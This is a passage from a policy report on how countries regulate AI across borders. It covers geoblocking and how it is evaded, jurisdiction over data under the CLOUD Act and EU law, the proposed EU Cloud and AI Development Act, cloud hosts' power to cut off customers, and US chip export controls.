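| United Kingdom, existing sector laws | Varies; often the product's maker or the service provider | Usually sales or users in the UK | Varies by law |

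Several of these laws can apply to one product at the same time. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which examines more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines, warns that a single AI decision can violate several of them and that the penalties can add up.

### Avoiding a country's rules by avoiding its users

If a rule applies only to developers with users in a country, a developer can avoid it by not serving users there. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list has included mainland China. Developers enforce such lists by geoblocking, or refusing connections that appear to come from certain places, and may also check phone numbers and payment cards.

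Some companies only delay entering a market. Google opened its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection authority said it had not received enough information about privacy. The delay gave the regulator some influence because Google wanted the EU market. A small country has less influence because a developer may decide that its users are not worth the legal work.

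Companies can also use a licence to restrict where a model is used. In September 2024, Meta released new Llama models with downloadable weights, but it did not license the versions that handle images to people living in the EU or companies based there. It still allowed Europeans to use finished products containing those models, so a licence like this would probably not keep a model off the EU market under the European Commission's later guidelines.

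Anthropic's September 2025 policy bars companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore cannot become a customer, even though Anthropic serves Singapore. Anthropic said it was concerned that such owners could be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so the ban was not mainly a way to avoid Chinese AI rules. It still shows that a developer can choose customers by ownership, a criterion that none of the laws in the table uses.

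These methods are much less useful for avoiding the rules of a developer's home state. A company with its researchers in New York would still be developing its model there even if it blocked every user in the state.

### How far VPNs and resale defeat the blocks

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so the developer sees that server's location. This gets past a simple geoblock. Checks on phone numbers and payment cards are harder to pass, but resellers charge to pass them for other people.

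The clearest evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted its answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they bought access through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic had reason to find this traffic and the means to do it, but a large amount still got through. Smaller resellers are presumably harder to notice.

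Authorised resale can also let people use a model in countries its developer excludes, because the developer's country list binds a reseller only as far as their contract does. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, from data centres outside China.

Blocks work better against organisations that need a dependable service. A French hospital needs a contract, invoices and someone to call, and would be unlikely to run its emergency room on an account that the developer might close at any moment. Individuals and companies willing to deceive the developer worry less about losing access or support. A country list has almost no practical effect on models with open weights.

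A developer may remain outside a country's law even if users there get around its block. Rules about offering a service or placing a product on a market generally concern what the supplier does, and a developer that makes a serious effort to keep users out has a good argument that it is not supplying them. The Commission takes a similar view of "unauthorised" use in its guidelines on transparency. South Korea's test may still cover the developer, since the model could affect Korean users whether or not the developer wanted them. In most countries, some people will probably use the model while their government has little legal authority over the company that made it.

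### Can countries regulate through local deployers?

Hacker and colleagues use the term "deployer states" for countries that use AI models but do not develop them. In an essay on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, they argue that even small deployer states can enforce their own rules on how models are used.

Training a leading model takes enormous resources, but adapting one for a hospital or a bank is much like ordinary software development, so the essay predicts that many companies will do it. These companies, the deployers, are within the country, so the regulator can punish them without foreign help. Because there are many of them, they are less likely to share an interest in weak enforcement, and a company that follows the rules has reason to complain about a competitor that doesn't. Private lawsuits can then supplement the regulator's enforcement. The regulator also faces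 less competition for expert staff than it would from a few very rich companies. All of this depends on the deployer market staying competitive, which the essay makes the first aim of policy.

The argument about location is convincing for duties that a deployer can perform itself, but only when there is a local deployer. Someone in Lyon who asks an American chatbot about chest pain deals directly with the developer, with no French company in between.

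Having many deployers helps less than the essay suggests. It reduces each company's power over the regulator but gives the regulator many more companies to inspect. Deployers may also be independent of each other and still depend on the same few developers. If two hundred hospitals use tools built on the same faulty model, the regulator must get each one to work around the fault, while the developer could correct it once. Private lawsuits could spread the work of enforcement, but lawmakers have to allow them. New York's RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, and only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

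Colorado's 2024 AI Act is a discouraging example. It covered deployers as well as developers, and many deployers were within the state's reach. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged the law in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version based on giving notice. EPIC complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The comparison with France is imperfect because Colorado is subject to US federal law. Still, having deployers within reach did not protect the law from a developer and a national government that opposed it.

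The FRONTIER Act would divide powers roughly along the line the essay draws. States would lose much of their authority over what developers must disclose, audit and report, but would keep their authority over deployers and users. If Hacker and colleagues are right, states would keep the powers they can enforce best and would depend on federal officials for anything that requires changing the model.

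Hacker and colleagues largely accept this limit, writing that only a handful of states can effectively enforce their rules abroad. They recommend that other states work together to shape international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, so a small country has more influence there than it would have alone against a large developer. These standards matter under the EU AI Act, which presumes that a company following the recognised ones complies with the corresponding rules.

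But standards take time to develop. Delays in finishing them contributed to the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, even though the EU has far more money and staff for this work than most deployer states.

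## Does it matter where the data is stored?

Where data is stored matters less than it used to. Police who wanted data from a foreign server once had to ask the host country for help. In many cases they can now order a company under their jurisdiction to hand it over. For an AI model, that data includes the prompts and logs that anyone investigating a failure will want. But a government that can read these records can't necessarily make anyone act on them, and storing them in a country gives that country little control over the model.

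### From location to control

In December 2013, a US magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that a US warrant has no force in Ireland, so investigators should use the legal assistance treaty between the two countries. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could copy the emails without leaving the United States.

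Two judges agreed with the government, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The court reasoned that this law protects privacy, that the invasion of privacy would happen where the emails were stored, and that Congress had not indicated that the law applied abroad. The ruling was awkward in practice because you often can't tell much about an email's owner from where it is stored. Microsoft chose the data centre by asking customers where they lived, and didn't check the answer. Other companies moved data between countries automatically.

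The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018 but never decided it. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is in the United States or abroad. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

US courts already applied this test in civil lawsuits. Some take "control" to mean a legal right to obtain a document, and others accept the practical ability to get it. An American company that owns a German subsidiary outright will usually have both, while one that only licenses software to an independent German host may have neither.

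The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe. It gives the US government no direct access to foreign servers. Prosecutors who want the content of messages generally need a warrant based on probable cause of a crime, and US courts must have jurisdiction over the provider. An AI regulator investigating a bad triage decision could not use the Act. The control test still matters outside criminal cases. California's attorney general could presumably rely on it in the lawsuit against OpenAI to demand records the company keeps abroad.

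A provider can ask a US court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act's special procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, and the United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign one. If the country has no agreement, the provider depends on the court's willingness to weigh that country's interests.

### Canada's order against OVHcloud

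Canada, like the United States, has sought data stored abroad. In April 2024, its federal police demanded account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. The servers belonged to OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The order, dated 19 April, asked for subscriber and account details. It named both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, OVHcloud (2026) says in a statement on the case.

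OVHcloud objected that complying would break French law. A 1968 statute makes it a crime to send certain business information abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through a treaty or similar channel. In September 2025, a judge of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld the order anyway. In *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post on his blog privacylawyer.ca, the Canadian lawyer David Fraser complained that the court was ordering a French company to break a law meant to protect France's sovereignty over data.

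The American control test would not easily produce this result, because a subsidiary can't normally order its parent to open its files. The Canadian ruling relied on the French company's "virtual presence" in Canada. heise online's *Canadian Court* describes this reasoning as a threat to the business model of many international cloud providers. The judge drew on *Brecknell*, a 2018 case in which a British Columbia court allowed an order against Craigslist, an American website with no office in the province. Fraser thinks the judge stretched that precedent too far, according to european.cloud (2025).

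OVHcloud took the case to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, arguing that Canada should not order people in a friendly country to commit a crime at home when a treaty offers a lawful way to get the data. Heise online reported that France had already secured the data and was willing to hand it over through official channels. OVHcloud says French authorities offered to process a request within weeks.

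On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. The company says it will contest the charges and maintains that the laws of the place where data is stored should govern that data. Microsoft made a similar argument about Dublin.

The Canadian ruling is a single lower-court decision about account details, which are less sensitive than messages or prompts. But if higher courts accept its reasoning, a company could come within a country's legal reach just by doing business there online. Nearly every large cloud host and AI developer would then be within the legal reach of dozens of countries.

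### The EU's counter-rules

The EU has two main rules against foreign orders of this kind. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, such as the records of the triage patients. EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign judgment or official decision demanding such data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a company may still send the data if another part of the GDPR allows the transfer, but the exceptions are narrow. Breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

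Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU. In the hospital case, this could include logs of the model's speed and errors, as long as the logs identify no patient. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data where that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty applies and an order would create a conflict, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and lets the provider object before a court that can take EU legal interests into account. Even then, the provider should hand over as little as it can.

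Neither article binds a judge in New York or Ottawa, but both make it riskier for a company to obey that judge's order, so the company may have to choose which country's law to break.

The EU has also given itself a power similar to the one it resists. Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed criminal investigators in one EU country to send an order directly to a service provider in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Foreign companies that offer the covered services in the EU must name someone there to receive these orders. A French judge could order an American cloud company's Dublin office to hand over emails stored on a server in Virginia.

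The Regulation has safeguards. A judge or court must issue or approve any order for the content of messages, and the crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider can object that foreign law prohibits disclosure, but a court in the country that wants the data decides whether to uphold the order. EU governments negotiated and accepted this arrangement among themselves. The United States never agreed to it, so for data in Virginia the EU's position is hard to distinguish in principle from the American one.

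### What Microsoft could not guarantee

In June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that such a disclosure had never happened. He also said Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded.

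His answer follows from the control test. Microsoft can promise to store data in France and to contest an order, but not to disobey a valid one. Such disclosures seem to be rare. Amazon has also reported that, since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer content stored outside the United States. These are the companies' own accounts, and a hospital can't use them to predict what a future order might demand.

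Encryption offers some protection, because the host can hand over only scrambled data if the hospital alone holds the keys to its stored records. This works less well for a running model, which has to read a patient's symptoms to rank them. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory during processing so that the host's staff can't see it, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's designer. Encryption also conflicts with abuse monitoring. Amazon can review prompts for misuse on some models only because it keeps those prompts in a form its reviewers can read.

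### What this means for AI safety records

To find out why the model gave low priority to the man from Geneva, investigators would need the prompt, the answer, the version of the model and the hospital's instructions to it. Which governments can get these records depends more on how the model is delivered than on the city where they are stored. On the resale route, an American order to the developer would produce few of the hospital's prompts, because the host doesn't normally pass them on, but an order to the host's American parent could produce them. If the hospital ran a private copy, it would hold the logs itself, and US prosecutors would probably need France's help to get them.

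This broad reach could help safety investigations, since a fault may appear in several countries at once. But most of the powers described above belong to criminal investigators, not AI regulators. These powers may also discourage good record-keeping, because a developer that expects its internal incident reports to end up in several countries' courts has some reason to write fewer of them.

Data localisation, or requiring companies to keep certain data within a country or region, does not solve this. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information locally, and France requires certified hosts of health data to store it in the European Economic Area. Such rules make foreign access harder when no foreign company controls the data, but they don't usually change who must act when a model fails:

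- **Reporting.** If the hospital's host moved the logs from Virginia to Frankfurt, the same organisations would owe reports to the same authorities, because the EU AI Act assigns duties by role.
- **Updating.** The developer's weights and engineers don't have to be where the logs are.
- **Shutting down.** German authorities' power over the machines in Frankfurt comes from where the model runs, which may not be where its logs are.

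New York's RAISE Act comes closest to making storage location matter, but storing logs in the state would probably not be enough for the Act to apply unless a model also ran there.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that considers who owns and controls cloud companies, as well as location. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 15% in 2022, down from 29% in 2017. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70%. The proposal would require public bodies to buy cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the main criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

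| Level | Who may control the provider | What must be in the EU | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if the provider is established in the EU | Equipment and customer data, unless the public body requires otherwise | The provider itself |
| 2 | Anyone, but a foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign access and disruption | Also staff and technical support | Independent auditor |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | As level 2, with staff who are EU citizens | Independent auditor |
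| 4 | EU owners only, with no foreign control over the software | Much as level 3 | Independent auditor |

About 70% of public-sector activities would need only the first level, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Zuzanna Warso and Irion, 2026). At the other extreme, the Commission's working assumption is that about 1% of workloads would need level 4, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

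Level 1 would do little about the CLOUD Act. An American-owned host in Frankfurt could meet Level 1's location rules and still receive a CLOUD Act order through its parent company. The European Commission acknowledges this problem in the proposal's preamble, where it criticises the "sovereign" services that cloud companies already sell in Europe because they don't stop foreign laws from applying.

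At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented foreign governments and companies from accessing customer data. An American parent can't change American law, so it would have to make itself unable to comply with US demands for the data, perhaps by giving up the keys and any power over the German staff who hold them. It is unclear whether a US court would then agree that the parent had lost control. Warso and Irion conclude that level 2 still leaves room for sovereign-cloud arrangements involving the large American providers.

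Level 3 excludes American-owned hosts unless the Commission approves the United States as an associated country. To be approved, a country must have no power to obtain data in conflict with Article 32 of the Data Act. It must also be unable to force a provider to disrupt its service or, with limited exceptions, to apply sanctions. The United States appears to fail both tests. Warso and Irion still worry that the Commission could approve a country later under geopolitical pressure, and they want it to consult the public and publish its reasons.

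European ownership would not end foreign reach either, as the OVHcloud case shows. From level 2 up, an EU parent company must keep its foreign subsidiaries legally, technically and organisationally separate. OVHcloud says its subsidiaries are already independent companies, but Canada charged the French parent anyway. The levels also do not cover hardware, so a host could reach level 4 while using American-designed chips.

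The proposal deals with access and continuity and does not reassign the AI Act's safety duties. The European Commission describes the two laws as complementary and notes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". But some of the proposal's criteria would affect how well companies can carry out those safety duties.

One of them concerns logs, because at levels 2 to 4 data generated by using the service may not leave the EU "in any case". A developer in California could have trouble studying the logs of a failure in France, unless it had engineers in the EU or the hospital could describe the fault without sending the logs. The draft is not entirely consistent, because another criterion at levels 2 and 3 lets the public body decide that customer data may leave the EU.

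Another criterion, which applies at levels 2 and 3, requires hosts to block remote features in foreign software that could seriously tamper with or disrupt a system, including during updates. This would help protect the emergency room if a foreign government ordered the model's developer to cut it off, but it might also stop the developer from remotely withdrawing a dangerous version. The host could presumably still apply an update or withdrawal after checking it, but checking takes time, and the proposal has no faster route for urgent safety fixes.

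The proposal is still going through the EU's legislative process. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated in November, several EU stakeholders support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the law to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. Most of the law's rules would apply a year after it enters into force, so they are unlikely to affect the hospital before 2028.

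### The Frankfurt data centre

Several countries could try to obtain the prompt about the man from Geneva. French investigators would start with the hospital, which has its own logs. If they also needed the host's records, they could use the e-Evidence Regulation, though what they could get might depend on whether the man survived. Involuntary manslaughter carries up to three years in prison in France, enough for an order covering content. Causing an injury through carelessness usually carries two years at most, so an order might yield only account details.

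German investigators could go to the host's Frankfurt subsidiary under German law. American prosecutors investigating a crime, such as theft of the model, could serve a warrant on its parent in the United States. The GDPR would give the company grounds to resist, since the prompt contains a patient's symptoms. Switzerland has the closest connection to the patient but would probably have to ask France or Germany for help, unless its courts adopted reasoning like Canada's.

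The proposed Act would affect the hospital mainly if it is public. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) identifies healthcare as one of the sectors in which a public body may need more than level 1. France would have to assess whether emergency triage contributes to "the preservation of public order". That phrase could plausibly cover an emergency room, though it was not written with one in mind. If triage qualifies, the hospital would need a host at level 2 or above and would have up to 12 months to move. It could claim an exception if no recognised service offered a reasonable alternative or if the cost was disproportionate. A private hospital could choose to make a similar assessment, and the Commission could later make this compulsory for its sector.

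Suppose France chose level 3 and the hospital moved to a German-owned host in the same city. American prosecutors would lose their easiest route to the prompt. But the new host would need the developer's permission to run the same model, and the developer would still be in California, with the weights and the engineers who could repair the model.

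## What can the cloud host be made to do?

A cloud host can cut off a customer as quickly as a bank can freeze an account. Governments also make banks check who their customers are and keep records of their payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparable duties for cloud hosts, aimed at the few customers that train or run the most powerful models. How well these duties would work depends on what a host can observe.

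### Four roles for a host

| Role | What the host would do | What it can observe or control | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Its buildings, machines and network | Weaknesses in the customer's own systems; probably hackers backed by a state |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their usage | Names, payment details, chips rented, hours used | What the chips were computing |
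| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they tell regulators | Identity documents; whether a large job looks like training or everyday use | Which data a model learned from, or whether a safety test took place |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer's access | The customer's account and machines | Which of the customer's models is causing harm |

A cloud host can fairly easily calculate the most computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips rented by their top speed and the rental time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of NVIDIA's H100, could perform 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. That is the threshold in California's SB 53. Real jobs run below top speed, so a closer estimate requires measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or power use. A regulator could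 use the maximum to rule out a training run above the threshold, but not to prove that one happened, because the customer might have trained twenty small models instead.

The host can also make a good guess at the type of job. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often already collect this kind of information to improve their services. In one experiment, software sorted jobs on AI chips into ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on jobs they generated themselves, using only a few hardware set-ups, and a customer could disguise its job by making it run somewhat less efficiently. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

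None of these measurements would reveal a bad triage ranking, because the chips do about the same work whether the answer is right or wrong. To find out more, the host would have to inspect the customer's code or data, which cloud contracts generally forbid without permission or a legal order. Heim and colleagues hope that chips with protected memory will eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

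Their proposal covers companies that rent out machines, but not services that sell access to a ready-made model, and the hospital uses such a service. A host selling this access knows more than one renting out machines, because it knows which model and version the customer is using and may review some prompts for misuse, as Amazon does. It can also act more precisely by withdrawing one model from one customer. But a reviewer looking for misuse would have no particular reason to question a triage ranking.

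### Customer checks in US law

The United States came closest to putting part of this into law. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the idea to an executive order Donald Trump issued in January 2021. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to set up customer identification programmes.

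The proposal would require hosts to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The government could order a host to restrict a customer or a whole country, but only after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Critics said that checking all foreign customers would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American companies' competitiveness. Heim and colleagues favoured checking only the largest users of computing, including American ones, because domestic developers could also produce dangerous models.

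Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, based on a copy from that March, lists the customer verification rule as proposed but not enacted. A year later, Curl and Rozenshtein described customer verification as "in flux". They also list a September 2024 rule as only proposed. It would have required reports on advanced AI development, including safety test results.

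Congress has since concentrated on the narrower problem of foreign companies renting time on advanced American chips they can't buy. This may be possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Biden administration had tried to limit such rentals in a wider export rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that once the rule was rescinded, no US export control would restrict cloud computing as such. TechRound reported, however, that the bureau had warned hosts they could still face penalties if they rented AI hardware to Chinese military projects.

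The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for remote use of controlled technology and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The House had also passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June the lobbying group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A day later, two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

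These measures deal with who rents American computing power and whether the customer is a security threat. They would do very little to stop a French hospital that gives its real name from using a faulty model.

### What the EU asks of hosts

The EU has no comparable rule on verifying AI customers, but hosts there have other duties. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to protect their systems and report significant incidents, which is close to the securer role. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must deal with notices about illegal content and inform the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what customers store.

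A bad triage ranking would normally fall outside both laws, because nobody has attacked the host's systems and the host has no reason to suspect a crime. The EU AI Act also seems to give no separate role to a host that only passes on a model, so a European host may be able to stop the hospital's model but have no duty to find out whether it should.

### The prosecutor's email

Hosts do cut customers off, though usually for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Three disputes in 2025 involved Microsoft, two of them over ordinary office software. A host could use the same control over accounts to withdraw an AI model.

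In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person named. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

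Microsoft disputes that account. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never suspended its services to the court. It did not say who disconnected him. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June but would not discuss the details, and the court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

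Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more specific when British MPs questioned him in February 2026 for the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). He said the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. When one MP then suggested that Microsoft had had to follow the sanctions and so Khan was cut off, Milward replied, "We did," and added that the court can switch its own users on and off. The two sides' accounts may be closer than they sound, since Microsoft could have told the court that Khan's account had to be closed and left the court to close it.

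Heise online also reported that Microsoft's lawyers had found a way to avoid a repeat. In their view, the company only supplies a technical platform, and the customer decides which of its employees may use it. This might work when sanctions name one employee, but it would not help if sanctions named the whole institution. That risk grew in July 2026, when the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign against the court that included sanctions on organisations working with it (Quell, 2026, *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension*).

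In September, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the International Criminal Court because of US sanctions (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*, 2026). That would be a much larger cut-off than the one in 2025, but a single brief report is weak evidence for it. The court does seem to be preparing for such a loss. Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026) discusses how it is dealing with the need to move away from American technology.

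### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia. A few days later, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams.

Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had blocked it without notice from its own data and from software it had paid for. It also argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was relying on its own interpretation of EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. The case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension had been lawful.

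EU sanctions apply to business done wholly or partly in the EU, and Microsoft has large operations in Ireland, so it may have had good reason to worry. Its quick reversal suggests that it had some room for judgement. An American company had cut off an Indian customer because of a European rule, and the customer's first effective remedy was to sue after it had been cut off.

### The Israeli military unit

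The third customer lost its services because of the host's own terms. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Israeli military replied that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft (2025) had said in May that an earlier review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

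The company opened a new review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith did not say that Microsoft had confirmed what was in the recordings.

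This is probably the best real test so far of what a host can learn without reading its customers' data. Microsoft could confirm who the customer was, what it had bought and where the storage was. Smith admitted that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from getting. Without those sources, the company might never have acted.

### Should governments regulate hosts?

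Regulating hosts is attractive mainly because there are few of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the machines on which most developers train and deploy their models, so a regulator could reach hundreds of developers through three companies. They can also act immediately. Curl and Rozenshtein add that all three are headquartered in the United States, which gives American lawmakers more freedom to design rules. For a French regulator, this has both advantages and drawbacks, because Washington can put pressure on the parent companies.

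A fast cut-off helps only if the decision is right, and it can do more damage than intended. Sanctions on one man disrupted a prosecutor's work, and a refinery lost its email because of who owned its shares. If a host suspended the hospital's whole account over one bad model, the emergency room might lose its patient records too. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's access or pausing one job, and an appeals procedure. But on rented machines the host usually can't tell which of a customer's models is at fault, so it may have to act against the whole account or not at all.

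Officials could also misuse the power. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials might target companies the governing party dislikes, or threaten a cut-off to get something unrelated to safety. The ICC case makes this hard to dismiss, since Washington was pressuring a court over its warrants. Microsoft has promised to defend its government customers in US courts, but a customer that loses its service would still need a way to operate while the case is heard.

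Privacy is a harder problem for deployed models than for training. Heim and colleagues point out that their proposal concerns a small number of large companies, and that data-protection law mostly protects individuals. That is a fair answer for records of a training run, but the hospital's prompts contain patients' symptoms, and a host could not check the model's answers without reading them. Even records without such content could cause friction if a host had to report foreign customers to Washington. For close allies, Heim and colleagues propose that the host report to the government of the customer's own country (France, for the hospital group), which could then share some information with the United States.

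Several hosts also have a financial interest in the models they would be checking. Google trains its own, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think these ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps, in the longer term, licensing hosts and limiting the closest partnerships. But a host that sells its own model might also be quicker to suspend a competitor's.

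This suggests that hosts should mainly carry out safety decisions made by others. A host can confirm who a customer is, keep usage records and withdraw a model when a competent authority orders it. It is badly placed to decide whether a triage tool is safe, because it lacks medical knowledge and doesn't know what happened to the patient. The rules would still need to specify which authority can order a withdrawal and how quickly a customer can challenge the order.

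They would also have to deal with customers who leave. Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a *Guardian* excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not comment. Most customers can't move that fast. A hospital, for example, would have to retest its triage tool on the new service. But the EU's Data Act is meant to make switching easier. It requires hosts to help departing customers and, from January 2027, bars them from charging for it.

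Leaving is hardest for companies training the largest models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If a government sets its threshold just above today's largest models, a developer trying to hide the next one by splitting the work would need more than ten hosts, each with very large capacity. A deployed model is much easier to spread across hosts because each copy can run separately, and a customer that has downloaded the weights may not need a cloud host at all.

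If only one country regulates its hosts, some customers will move to hosts elsewhere, and those with something to hide have the most reason to move. Heim and colleagues therefore want common international rules, perhaps with a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. To persuade reluctant countries, the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to those that supervise their hosts properly. This would work only while participating countries controlled the supply of the best chips.

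## Does supplying the chips give a country control over the model?

Supplying chips gives a country little control over a model that already runs on them. The United States has tried hardest to turn chip supply into lasting control. Its rules can apply to a chip years after the sale, even when both the buyer and the seller are foreign. But those rules cover who uses the chip and don't regulate the model's output, such as its answers to a triage nurse.

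### How US export controls reach Frankfurt

An export control can require a US licence to export a chip from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to make an in-country transfer, which gives the chip a new user or a new use without moving it across a border. If the Frankfurt host sold some old chips to a Chinese company's German subsidiary, it would probably need a US licence even though the whole sale took place in Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located.

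The foreign direct product rule covers the host's chips even though they came from a factory in Taiwan and may never have been in the United States. The rule applies US export controls to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American tools. In 2020 the rule led TSMC to stop making advanced chips for Huawei, a Chinese company.

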